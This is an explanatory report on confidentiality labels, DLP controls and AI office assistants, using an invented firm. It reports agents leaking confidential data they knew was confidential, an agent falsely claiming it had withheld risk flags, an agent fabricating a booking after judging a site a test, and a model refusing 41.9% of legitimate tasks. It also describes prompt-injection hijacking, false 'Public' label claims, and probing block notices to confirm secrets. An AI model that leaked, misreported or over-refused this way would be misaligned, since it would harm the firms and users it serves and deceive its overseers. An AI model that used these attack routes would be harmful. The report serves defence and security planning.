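Suppose DLP software did block the email, and Joan now asks the assistant to remove the label so that the contract will go through. The assistant should decline, because she has said she wants the label removed to get around a control that her employer put in place. It should instead help her send the contract properly.

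Removing the label could mean deleting the header that warns the lawyer, changing the metadata that DLP software reads, or taking off the encryption.

OpenAI's permission to transform a user's own content doesn't cover gathering or sending labelled material, because it applies to information and not to actions. OpenAI's 2025 rules on private data count a change to sharing settings as a flow of information and forbid a model to give anyone new access without explicit authorisation. When an authorised tool accepts information about a file's sensitivity and handling requirements, the model should pass it on. OpenAI doesn't discuss office labels by name, so applying these rules to them is an inference, but the rules fit closely.

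Joan has explicitly asked for the removal, but she may not have the authority to decide it. Lowering a label, or releasing data despite it, is called declassification when somebody with the authority decides to do it. Tarnbeck might give that authority to a file's author, to the directors or only to the board. The assistant can check in the labelling software whether Joan has the right to change this label. It shouldn't assume she does because she is senior or sounds confident.

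The assistant should explain what removing the label would do and suggest another route, such as having an administrator approve this one recipient or having Joan share a link that only the lawyer can open. It has no reason to report her to her manager. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI forbids models to enforce law or morality on their own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and not one for its models to pursue by themselves. Tarnbeck's software can record label changes without the assistant reporting them.

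The request could be proper if the reason were different, for example if Tarnbeck had completed the purchase and published the contract, or if an automatic policy had labelled a blank template by mistake. If Joan had the right to lower the label, the assistant should lower it through the labelling software, so that there is a record of who changed it and why. The assistant could mention any consequence she might have overlooked, but it should leave the decision to her.

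### A tool result reports that a label has been lowered

Joan is preparing a briefing for the sales team. The assistant runs a search, and one result includes a line stating that Offer terms.docx is now Public. The assistant should not act on that line until it has checked the file's label in the system that stores labels.

OpenAI's rule about tool results doesn't quite resolve this, because the line is a factual claim, not an instruction. An assistant has to believe many such claims to work at all. For example, a search result that gives a file's date is ordinarily good evidence of the date. But believing this claim would remove a safeguard, and an attacker could have written it.

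Models seem inclined to believe claims about who may see a file. In Mahapatra's trials, Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed far more when a header marked the record as public. The models that Wang and colleagues tested relied on lists of permitted audiences even when the lists were wrong. So falsely telling a model that a file has a lower confidentiality label may help an attacker more than directly ordering the model to send it.

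The assistant can usually rely on a label in a dedicated field that the labelling software fills in. A label in a document's text, a comment or a file name is less reliable, because anyone with permission to edit that item could have put it there. Where the sources disagree, the assistant should follow the stricter label until someone with authority resolves the difference.

This caution costs very little. A check that reliably exposes a false claim is worthwhile whenever *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *L* is the loss if the assistant wrongly releases the file, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a leak of the highest price would cost Tarnbeck £500,000 and a check takes £5 worth of Joan's time. The assistant should check unless the chance of a false claim is below one in 100,000. The assistant can be readier to accept claims that a label has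 been raised, because a false one usually does less harm, delaying work that can resume later.

The assistant should tell Joan that one result describes the file as Public but the file library still shows it as Highly Confidential, so it has left the terms out of the briefing for now. If she had wanted a summary only for herself, the assistant could have written it without checking, because she is allowed to read the file under either label.

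If the labelling software confirmed the change and gave the date and the name of the director who approved it, the objection to using the file would no longer apply. But that confirmation wouldn't be a reason to send the file to anyone. The sales team's briefing may not need the price, and a Public label doesn't mean that Joan asked for it to be sent.

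## How often do current agents leak confidential material?

In tests of ordinary office work, agents have mishandled confidential material in between 0% and nearly 90% of runs. The rate varies so much with the task and the model that Tarnbeck can't use any single figure to predict how often Joan's assistant will leak. In an attack, the rate also depends on how many times the attacker can try.

### A report for publication

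The highest rate comes from a test by Cyberhaven, which sells data security software. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), Cyberhaven asked agents running on five models to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal files on the subject, including customer data and board papers, and the sensitive files were marked confidential. Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs.

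Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaked in 57 of 60 runs. The other two models leaked in 30 of 40. In 16 of the open-weight models' runs, the agent made whole confidential files public. Other leaks consisted of facts taken from such files. The agents often recognised during the task that the information was confidential but made it public anyway.

The 87% figure comes from 100 runs of one task at one simulated firm, so it is fairly precise for that task but is weak evidence about others. The task was also easy to get wrong, because it ended in publication and the agent had access to confidential files on the same subject. The leaks appear genuine. Software classified the results, and human reviewers who checked 29 runs found that confidential information had become public in all of them, although they agreed with the software's exact classification in only 26.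 Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in alarming results, but it did not include its own product for agents in the test.

Similar leaks have happened at real companies. *PixelLeak*, by the security company Glow, reports more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers had asked coding agents to summarise their changes, attach screenshots and submit the work for review, and the agents put the screenshots where anyone could see them. Some showed billing records (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Glow didn't count the screenshots that agents handled safely, so its figures don't show how often agents leak. Labels would probably have prevented few of these leaks, because a new screenshot ordinarily has no confidentiality label.

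### Twelve tasks on two test systems

The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested a wider range of work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for twelve tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, handling a refund and turning support tickets into public help pages. Each institute contributed six tasks and ran all twelve on its own test system, ten times per task for each of three unnamed models.

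Another model graded each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, some about whether the agent did the job and others about how it handled data. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every applicable data-handling criterion.

| Agent | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's system | Singapore's tasks, Korea's system | Korea's tasks, Singapore's system | Korea's tasks, Korea's system |
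|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (closed) | 51.7% | 56.7% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| Model B (closed) | 100% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Model C (open-weight) | 55.0% | 47.5% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

Most of the failed runs broke only one or two criteria, and not every broken criterion is a leak. For example, inviting an extra person to a meeting counts as a failure. But a strict measure makes sense for secrets, since one disclosure can do the damage.

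Model B was almost perfect on Singapore's tasks but failed in at least 40% of runs on Korea's. Tarnbeck would have badly misjudged the model if it had tested it on only the first six tasks.

The choice of model mattered most when someone pressed the agent for information. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop was late asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. On Singapore's system, Models A and C completed the job in every run but failed at least one data-handling criterion each time, while Model B never failed any.

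Measured rates can depend a lot on the test system. In an earlier round with different models, reported in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the best model met every data-handling criterion in 57% of runs on Singapore's system and 35% on Korea's. The institutes had agreed on the tasks, and they attribute the gap to differences in how they set up the tests and the agents.

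The same round shows how a weak agent can look careful. On Korea's system, the smallest model met 7% of the criteria for doing the job. 82% of the data-handling criteria never applied, because the agent had not got far enough to break them, and it met 60% of the rest.

### Agents that do more of the task

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines this link between completing a task and leaking. In each of its 125 invented office tasks, an agent has to search a user's emails, chats and calendar and then write to somebody. In one, a data scientist wants the head of department to approve more computing power. The agent finds messages containing usage figures, which the head needs, and a remark about playing video games while the computers were down, which the data scientist would rather keep private.

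Each task normally had four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. The researchers measured the share of needed items the agent passed on, the share of sensitive items it disclosed, and the share of tasks in which it disclosed at least one sensitive item.

| Model | Needed items passed on | Sensitive items disclosed | Tasks with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 96.2% | 14.6% | 31.1% |
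| Grok-3 | 95.0% | 26.7% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 11.2% | 27.8% |
| o3 | 92.8% | 13.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 87.7% | 22.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 8.8% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.9% | 8.4% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.1% | 6.1% | 15.8% |

Agents that shared more of the information the recipient needed also tended to disclose more information the recipient should not see. The correlation between the two rates was 0.40, so one accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other.

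Part of this is almost unavoidable, because an agent that writes very little can't leak much. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest disclosure rate but left out nearly half of what the recipients needed. Among the seven models that passed on at least 85% of the needed items, the correlation between the first and last columns is only about 0.15. GPT-4.1 was as useful as Grok-3 and leaked in half as many tasks. Tarnbeck therefore doesn't have to accept more leaks to get a more useful assistant, though it can't assume that a more capable model will leak less.

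Fu and colleagues also compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 and found that the larger versions were more useful but also leaked more. They suggest that small models miss sensitive details in long documents, while large models find them and prioritize the user's request over unwritten rules. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

GPT-5 also leaked more when the user told it to be thorough. When the user listed sources to consult, the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled, and the agent passed on less of what the recipient needed. Joan might easily write such a request without realising that it makes a leak more likely.

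Instructions to be careful helped only a little. When GPT-5 was told in general terms to withhold sensitive information, it disclosed some in 21.3% of tasks, down from 27.8%, but the share of needed items it passed on also fell, from 93.0% to 81.0%. When it was told to consider who was writing to whom and whether each item suited that recipient, it disclosed sensitive information in 22.1% of tasks and passed on 84.9% of the needed items. Explicit warnings about a particular fact reduced disclosure much more, perhaps because these general instructions still left the agent to work out which facts were sensitive.

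In LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026), Eerke Boiten, a professor of cybersecurity, argues that language models extrapolate from things that happen, whereas keeping a secret means that something does not happen. This may help to explain why models do worse when nobody has told them not to share something, but the argument goes too far if it implies that they can't follow such an instruction.

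The models were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues, but some of their mistakes would have been disastrous for Tarnbeck. LeadDev describes an agent negotiating a software renewal that told the vendor about its own side's tactics, contingency budget and planned acquisition. Fu and colleagues also mention an agent that revealed a walk-away price, like the highest price in Offer terms.docx, during a negotiation.

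CI-Work reports its rates with decimals, but they are not that precise. GPT-5.2 generated most of the material and judged the results, and it agreed with human judges on 83% to 91% of the items they checked. Each task has four sensitive items, so small judging errors add up. If the judge wrongly reported a disclosure for 3% of the items that an agent had withheld, an agent that leaked nothing would appear to leak in 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%, of tasks.

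The nine models are also no longer current. A comparison by UKP Lab, a German research group, includes some newer models, though not the newest. Of the models it compared, only Claude Opus 4.7 was both capable and careful. GPT-5.4 leaked relatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time. Refusing that often would block a lot of legitimate work at Tarnbeck.

### Asking the user first

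Tarnbeck might hope Joan would catch what the model misses. The agents in Cyberhaven's test could ask a simulated user for permission, but that user always told them to use their own judgement. A careful person might have said no, so the test was harsh in that respect.

However, a careful user would rarely have had the chance to object. In 69 of the 87 runs that leaked, the agent had not raised the confidential material with the user. In 54, it published before the user had replied. A user who refused permission every time the agent did raise the material would have prevented at most 18 leaks, lowering the rate from 87% to 69%.

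Even a more suspicious user who asked to see the report before it went out could have stopped at most 33 of the 87 leaks, because the agent didn't wait for an answer in the other 54.

An agent can also misreport what it did. Baek and colleagues describe a refund task in which the customer's record contained internal risk flags. The agent noted that it must not reveal them, copied them into its message to the customer, and then reported that it had not revealed them. In another task, an agent told a new employee that the staff handbook was attached when it wasn't. Baek and colleagues give no count of these false reports, but they recommend checking an agent's claims against the record of its actions.

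An organisation that discovers the problem partway through may still be unable to stop it. TechRepublic's *‘Agents of Chaos’* cites a survey by Kiteworks, which sells data security products, in which 60% of organisations could not terminate a misbehaving agent.

### When an attacker can keep trying

None of these tests included prompt injection, so a good result is only weak evidence that a model will protect confidential material under attack. Claude Opus 4.7, the careful model in UKP Lab's comparison, was one of the models that PromptArmor hijacked in the Copilot Cowork attack, which worked in all five trials. An attack that succeeded less than 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance or less of working five times in a row, so this one was evidently dependable against that product. But a single demonstration doesn't show how often other injections work.

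Developers test for this more broadly. Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, called a system card, has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A success rate from such a test applies to the particular attacks, tools and safeguards tested. To apply it to Joan's assistant, Tarnbeck would need to know whether the tested agent could search files and send email, whether the attackers reworded their attacks after each failure, and whether the rate was for one attempt or many.

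The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate of each attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rates below are invented to show the effect.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
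| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who can try 100 times will probably succeed. The attempts can also go to people other than Joan. If the stranger emails all three hundred of Tarnbeck's employees and each one's assistant reads the message, the chance that at least one assistant obeys is about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help the defender or the attacker. If a message reliably fails against a model, resending it achieves nothing. But an average success rate of 1% could mean that one wording in a hundred works every time, and an attacker who found that wording could use it against every firm with the same assistant.

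Failed attempts are also a chance to catch the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, each failure has a 50% chance of producing a warning, and Tarnbeck shuts the attacker out after the first warning. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2%, even with unlimited attempts. An assistant that tells Joan about suspicious instructions may therefore protect Tarnbeck more than one that is slightly harder to fool but ignores them silently. Warnings help only if somebody acts on them and the attacker can't return from another address.

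A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that influence a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These were general audits of behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed what the model did. It could make a model more careful than it would be with Joan's real mail, or less careful, as when an agent in the Korean and Singaporean test decided that a flight-booking site was only a demonstration and made up the reservation.

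### How much to leave to the model and the user

The model's judgement helps reduce everyday mistakes but is too unreliable to be the only protection for something like the takeover price. GPT-5 leaked in about one in six of the CI-Work tasks that involved writing to outsiders. Joan's assistant sends ten messages a week outside the firm. If one in twenty of those required it to separate secrets from facts the recipient needed, the same error rate would produce about four leaks a year. Tarnbeck might tolerate that for routine business, but one of the four could reveal the highest price it will pay. A newer model might do much better, and Tarnbeck could find out by testing it on invented files that resemble its own.

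Joan's approval is useful if the assistant can't send anything until she answers and she sees the actual message and address. It is much less useful if the model decides when to ask and describes the action to her, because its description will leave out any secret it failed to detect. A hijacked assistant might also describe the stranger's request as Joan's.

Fu draws a similar conclusion in LeadDev's article: "We cannot just trust the model itself." Fu wants code, policies and retrieval controls around the agent to determine what information it can show to whom. These controls would still apply when the model misjudges a message or follows a stranger's instructions, as long as the model can't switch them off.

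## What happens when an organisation uses labels to block an assistant?

The assistant stops using the text of labelled files, but its answers may still show that those files exist, and it can still use sensitive files that have no label. Suppose Tarnbeck decides that Joan can manage the purchase without Copilot's help. It turns on a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Highly Confidential material out of Copilot's answers. Software enforces the rule, so it should work even when a stranger's email has hijacked the assistant. However, Microsoft's software has to apply the rule correctly, and for part of early 2026 it did not.

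### From question to answer

Text from one of Tarnbeck's stored files has to pass up to four checks before Copilot can use it in an answer to Joan:

1. Copilot works with Joan's permissions, so it can't use a file she isn't allowed to open.
2. Its search leaves out any SharePoint site that an administrator has hidden with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery.
3. If the file has encryption, Copilot checks that Joan has the right to view it and the right to copy text from it, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT.
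4. If a DLP rule names the file's label, Copilot does not process the content.

Microsoft describes permissions as the first requirement and the DLP rule as a further restriction. The rule affects only Copilot. Bertram (2026) points out in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that it does not change anyone's permissions, so Joan can still open the file herself.

Only the DLP rule needs a label, since permissions and hidden sites work without one. A label often turns on encryption, but Microsoft says its AI products can check the same two rights when a file was encrypted some other way.

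If none of Tarnbeck's sites is hidden, the other three checks treat the five files like this:

| File | Joan's permissions | Encryption | DLP rule for Highly Confidential | Can Copilot use the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer terms.docx | Allow | Allows, because Joan may copy | Blocks | No |
| Salary review.xlsx | Allow | None | Does not apply to Confidential | Yes |
| Bank call notes.docx | Allow | None | Finds no label | Yes |
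| Canteen rota.docx | Allow | None | Does not apply to General | Yes |
| Board minutes.docx | Block | Not reached | Not reached | No |

Copilot can no longer read Offer terms.docx, but it can still find the highest price in Joan's notes.

### Permissions and encryption

The permission check works well only if the permissions are set correctly. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Redmond (2026) recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot, many customers' permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and their security relied on obscurity. Bertram gives the example of an analyst who can read Highly Confidential board papers because somebody added a project group to the library three years ago. Removing that permission would protect the papers from a hijacked assistant and from a thief who signed in as the analyst. A DLP rule for Copilot would not stop the thief from opening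 them directly.

According to Microsoft, whoever encrypts a file always keeps the right to copy from it. If Joan encrypted Offer terms.docx herself, a setting that stopped everyone else from copying from it would not stop her assistant from reading it. The people who write an organisation's secrets are often the ones who encrypt them, so their assistants may be the most useful to hijack.

Encryption applied separately from a document's label can also fail to keep the text out of Copilot Chat. Microsoft gives the example of a document labelled General to which a user has added restrictions by hand. Copilot Chat can return its content even to someone who is allowed to view the document but not copy from it.

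A stricter option, Double Key Encryption, requires two keys, one of which the organisation keeps. Copilot can't read files encrypted this way, even when their author asks it to. Tarnbeck would have to run its own key service, which is a lot of work for a firm of three hundred people with a few files to protect.

### Hiding a site from search

Restricted Content Discovery could protect Joan's notes without a label if she kept them in a SharePoint site where it was turned on. It removes the site's files from organisation-wide search and Copilot, but people with permission can still open them.

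Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes an exception for files that a user had recently worked with, which Microsoft removed in 2026. Microsoft says that files a user has recently viewed, edited or shared no longer appear in Copilot or search if they come from a hidden site. That closes a significant gap, since the files Joan worked on this week are probably the ones a thief would want. The Copilot Cowork attack, for example, targeted recently used files.

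CIAOPS's *Restrict SharePoint content discovery for Copilot* (2025) notes that the setting doesn't cover OneDrive, where staff keep their own files. If Joan saved her notes there, hiding the finance team's site would not help. Once she had opened a file from a hidden site, Copilot in Word could also use it, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025).

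CIAOPS also relays a warning that hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete. Copilot would have to answer Joan's question about cash flow without the finance team's files, even though she can open them all.

### What the DLP rule covers

The DLP rule is more precise, because it can block one file and leave others in the same folder available. However, it doesn't cover emails sent before 1 January 2025 or calendar invitations. Changes to the rule can also take up to four hours to reach Copilot. If Tarnbeck discovered an attack at noon and added a label to the rule, the assistant might still be reading files with that label at four o'clock.

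The rule used to cover only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, because Copilot's software used a file's online address to look up its label. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes a change that lets the Office app supply the label instead, so the rule can also cover a file open on Joan's own computer.

Microsoft says DLP can't scan the contents of files that a user uploads with a question, which leaves another gap. Joan might well respond to a block by uploading a copy of Offer terms.docx. The highest price would then be in the assistant's context, and an attack like EchoLeak takes data from there without searching for it.

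Even Microsoft's own assistants treat the rule differently. Channel Agent, which answers questions in Teams channels, can summarise files that a DLP rule keeps out of Copilot. It checks whether the person asking has the right to copy from a file, but it doesn't check everyone else in the channel, so its answer could show colleagues the contents of a file they can't open. Microsoft warns the person asking about this, and an administrator can turn the agent off.

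A label can also carry a separate setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, that keeps Copilot away from a file in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook but not in Teams or Copilot Chat. This setting is easy to confuse with the DLP rule. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) quotes Microsoft's description of the setting in an article about a failure of the DLP rule. An administrator who chose the setting instead of the rule might wrongly believe the label blocked Copilot everywhere.

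### Project Bunny

An assistant's answer can still reveal that blocked content exists. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's office software, tested this in February 2026 and reported the result in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). With a DLP rule in place for the label Confidential, he sent an email with that label about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content, because the message was marked as sensitive internal correspondence.

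The rule protected the text of the email, but someone who had only guessed the project's name would have learned that the project existed and that a message about it was sensitive.

An attacker could learn more by asking about several names. Suppose the attacker knows that Tarnbeck wants to buy one of eight pump makers. If only one name produces a reply about withheld material, that company is probably the target. If one question can cover several names, three questions are enough, because each one halves the list. The attacker could still pick the wrong company, since Tarnbeck might also have a confidential supply contract with one of the other seven.

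This works best for an intruder who has signed in as Joan, because a hijacker sees only what the assistant sends out. If the software showed a notice on Joan's screen without passing it to the model, an injected instruction couldn't make the model forward it.

The wording of these replies has changed several times:

| When | What the user saw when a DLP rule blocked something |
|---|---|
| March 2025, in a preview | Nothing. Two of Redmond's three test documents disappeared from the results |
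| February 2026 | A reply that a message existed, that it was marked sensitive and that Copilot couldn't disclose it |
| From July 2026 | A standard notice that an organisational policy had restricted some content |
| By November 2026 | A similar notice, with a link that the organisation can point to a page of its own |

The standard notice reveals less than the reply in Redmond's test because it doesn't show whether the item is a file or an email, or that anyone marked it. An attacker can still use the notice to confirm a guess if it appears for one company's name and not for another's.

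The citations may reveal more than the notice. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot doesn't use a blocked item's content, but the item can still appear among an answer's citations. An intruder might therefore see a title with "Highly Confidential" beside it, and SearchLeak showed that a title alone can be worth stealing. If Joan had named her file "Offer for" followed by the competitor's name, blocking its text would not have protected that secret.

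### What a less revealing answer costs

Redmond preferred the way the 2025 preview silently omitted files, and wrote that it was "just the way you'd want it" with sensitive data. He is right as far as secrecy goes, but an honest user can't tell a silently omitted file from one that doesn't exist.

Suppose Joan asks Copilot what Tarnbeck has decided about the purchase. Copilot leaves out Offer terms.docx without telling her and bases its answer on an older, unlabelled email that gives a lower price. If she trusts the answer, she may give the bank the wrong figure. A notice that a file had been left out would have prompted her to open it herself, which she is allowed to do.

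Microsoft introduced the standard notice to help honest users. Microsoft (2026) explained that the earlier variety of messages could make it hard to understand why content was unavailable, and that users should know a policy was responsible, not a fault in the service. Redmond (2026) explains in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that organisations could not previously change where the notice's link led. Tarnbeck could now use the link to send Joan to a page that tells her whom to ask.

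Another design would put a warning under every answer that Copilot may have left out restricted material. Because the warning would appear whether or not Copilot had withheld anything, an attacker would learn nothing from it. Joan would also learn nothing about the answer in front of her, and she would soon stop reading the warning.

The current notice seems a reasonable compromise for most material. Joan is already allowed to know that Offer terms.docx exists, so she learns nothing improper from it. If a project's existence is secret, Tarnbeck would do better to hide the whole site from search and accept less complete answers.

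### The rule that missed two folders

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although a data loss prevention (DLP) rule should have excluded them. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed the fault (CW1226324) to "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders in Outlook despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

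Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February. On 10 February it said that the fix was still spreading through its systems and that it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. It later told Knutsson that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers (Knutsson, 2026, *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*).

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, which some accounts give as the date it began. It must have existed earlier, perhaps for much longer. Microsoft published the advisory that Redmond cites 13 days after the first report, and the fix was still rolling out a week after that.

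The scale is also unclear. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident notices don't show when the defect entered the software, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. Microsoft classed the incident as an advisory, which Knutsson says usually means limited scope or impact. Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time, but only organisations that had set up such a rule could have relied on it.

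Redmond thought the fault should have been easy to catch, since people send confidential email all the time and a copy normally goes to Sent Items. He considered the fault less serious in the Drafts folder, because nobody else has received those messages. It also affected his own organisation, but he didn't notice until a reader's comment alerted him. By then the fix had arrived, so the Project Bunny test shows how the rule behaved after the repair.

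A user has little reason to notice when the rule stops working. Joan just gets a helpful answer about an email she wrote herself. Tarnbeck could catch the failure sooner by repeating Redmond's test on a schedule, with an invented project and one labelled message in each kind of folder. It could also check Microsoft's audit log, which records the files Copilot used in an interaction and any labels on them.

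### "Already authorized to see"

Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but accepted that Copilot had not behaved as designed.

The fault did not let people use Copilot to read email they couldn't already open, because Copilot still worked with each user's own permissions. Microsoft described the affected messages as ones the user had written, so in ordinary use Copilot was summarising users' own messages for them.

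But Tarnbeck's DLP rule is meant for files and messages that Joan is authorised to see. If she weren't authorised, the permission check would stop Copilot before the rule was needed. The software wasn't enforcing the policies in those two folders, though their settings may have remained intact.

The fault could have exposed a labelled email during a hijacking. Joan emails the highest price to the firm's lawyer and labels the message Highly Confidential, and a copy stays in Sent Items. A few days later, the stranger's message hijacks her assistant, which searches her mail for the purchase. The DLP rule should keep the text of her email away from the model, but the fault lets the model read it. If the attacker also has a way to get data out, the attacker gets the price. Microsoft's statement would still be true as worded, because every request came from Joan's account and was for a message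 she was entitled to read.

The fault removed one safeguard from two folders. None of these accounts mentions an attacker who used it, and stealing the messages would still have required a successful injection and a way to send the data out. But the labels stayed on the messages, so an attacker could still have used the word "Confidential" to choose among them during the weeks when the label did not protect them from Copilot.

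Microsoft has also developed a DLP control that stops Copilot from referring to email from external or untrusted domains, summarising it or using it as a source. According to Microsoft, an administrator has to turn the control on, and Copilot then continues to answer from the organisation's internal sources. The control needs no labels, and it would have kept the stranger's email out of Joan's morning summary. It would also keep out messages from suppliers, the bank and the outside lawyer unless Tarnbeck could list their domains as trusted. If it did, an attacker might write from a supplier's hijacked account.

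### Missing labels and false alarms

Even a blocking rule that works perfectly can't protect a file that has no label. On an event page that Trevor_Rusher (2026) posted on Microsoft's community site, one customer asked how to label "vast volumes" of existing SharePoint content so that Copilot could not reach it. Staff can label new files as they create them, but people or software must go back and label the old ones.

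Software can do some of this labelling, but it makes errors. The models that Thornton and colleagues tested mislabelled roughly one in five to one in seven clinical documents, and the best system in the study of diplomatic cables was right 90.72% of the time.

An accuracy of 91% sounds adequate for a blocking rule, but about half of those cables were sensitive. In the invented firm with 50,000 files, only 500 were valuable. Treat those 500 as the sensitive ones, and suppose that a classifier is right 90.72% of the time about sensitive and ordinary files alike. If the firm blocked every file that the classifier marked as sensitive, the result would be:

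| | Blocked | Available to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sensitive files | 454 | 46 |
| 49,500 ordinary files | About 4,590 | About 44,910 |

Only 9% of the blocked files would be sensitive, so staff would reasonably conclude that most blocks are mistakes. For half the blocks to be correct, the classifier would have to mark fewer than 1% of ordinary files as sensitive while still catching the same 454 sensitive files.

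Cautious staff can cause the same problem. If they marked 1% of the ordinary files Highly Confidential, they would needlessly block the assistant from another 495 files, about as many as there are sensitive files.

Missing labels are harder to count than mistaken blocks, because nobody complains about them. In the earlier version of the example, staff had labelled 1,000 files but missed 100 valuable ones, which were among the 49,000 unlabelled files, or one in 490. If an auditor read 300 unlabelled files at random, the chance of finding none of the missed ones would be (1 − 1/490)³⁰⁰, or about 54%. The auditor would need to read nearly 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Looking first where secrets are likely, such as in the finance director's folders, would be a better use of the time.

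Microsoft plans a control that could help with unlabelled files. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that it would keep files and emails already classified as sensitive out of Copilot Cowork's answers even if they have no label, with release estimated for January 2027. It might catch Joan's notes of the bank call if the classifier treated a price in a page of informal notes as sensitive, but it would cause false alarms if it did the same with ordinary notes. Tarnbeck can already count the blocks that its label rule would cause, because Microsoft lets administrators run the rule in simulation before enforcing it. Tarnbeck could then read a sample of the flagged files to estimate how many of those blocks would be mistakes.

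## Can software stop labelled data from leaving when the model is fooled?

Software can stop labelled data from leaving if the label is right and the software tracks the data through the model and checks every route out. In some tests, agents with these controls resisted every injected instruction, but they completed fewer ordinary tasks, and the researchers supplied the labels themselves.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out the basic rules in the 1970s for military computers that held files at several levels of classification. A user may not read anything above their own clearance, and a program working with secret data may not write to a lower level. The writing rule guards against malicious software more than disloyal users. An officer with clearance might unknowingly run a program that uses the officer's access rights to copy secret files into an unclassified one.

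Joan's hijacked assistant is in much the same position. Tarnbeck's permissions already enforce the reading rule, but nothing reliably enforces the writing rule once the assistant has copied the highest price out of Offer terms.docx.

### Following a label from file to email

Information flow control applies the writing rule by tracking labels through every step of a computation and checking them before data leaves. It requires the labels to be ordered and a rule for combining them when data is mixed.

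Suppose a firm has three labels, Public, Internal and Confidential, from least to most restrictive. The notation *a* ⊑ *b* means that data labelled *a* may go to a place that accepts *b*, so Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Confidential. The join of two labels, written *a* ⊔ *b*, is the lowest label at least as restrictive as both. In a ranking like this one, it is the higher of the two.

A user at the firm asks an agent to email a consultant a summary of a memo and a budget. Outside addresses may receive only Public data.

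| Step | Label of the item | Label of the agent's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Public | Public |
| The agent reads the memo | Internal | Public ⊔ Internal = Internal |
| The agent reads the budget | Confidential | Internal ⊔ Confidential = Confidential |
| The agent writes the summary | Confidential, from the context | Confidential |
| The agent tries to email the summary | Confidential, to an address that accepts Public | Blocked, because Confidential ⊑ Public is false |

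The check uses only the labels, so the result would be the same if the model had misunderstood the request or a stranger's message had hijacked the agent. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises developers to assume that an injection or a model's own mistake can cause anything that a user's request could.

A ranking can't express that the outside lawyer may see Tarnbeck's offer but not its salaries. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list the permitted readers instead. The join of two labels is then the overlap of their lists. If Joan, the directors and the lawyer may read the offer terms, and Joan and the head of personnel may read the salary review, only Joan may read a document that draws on both.

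### Label creep

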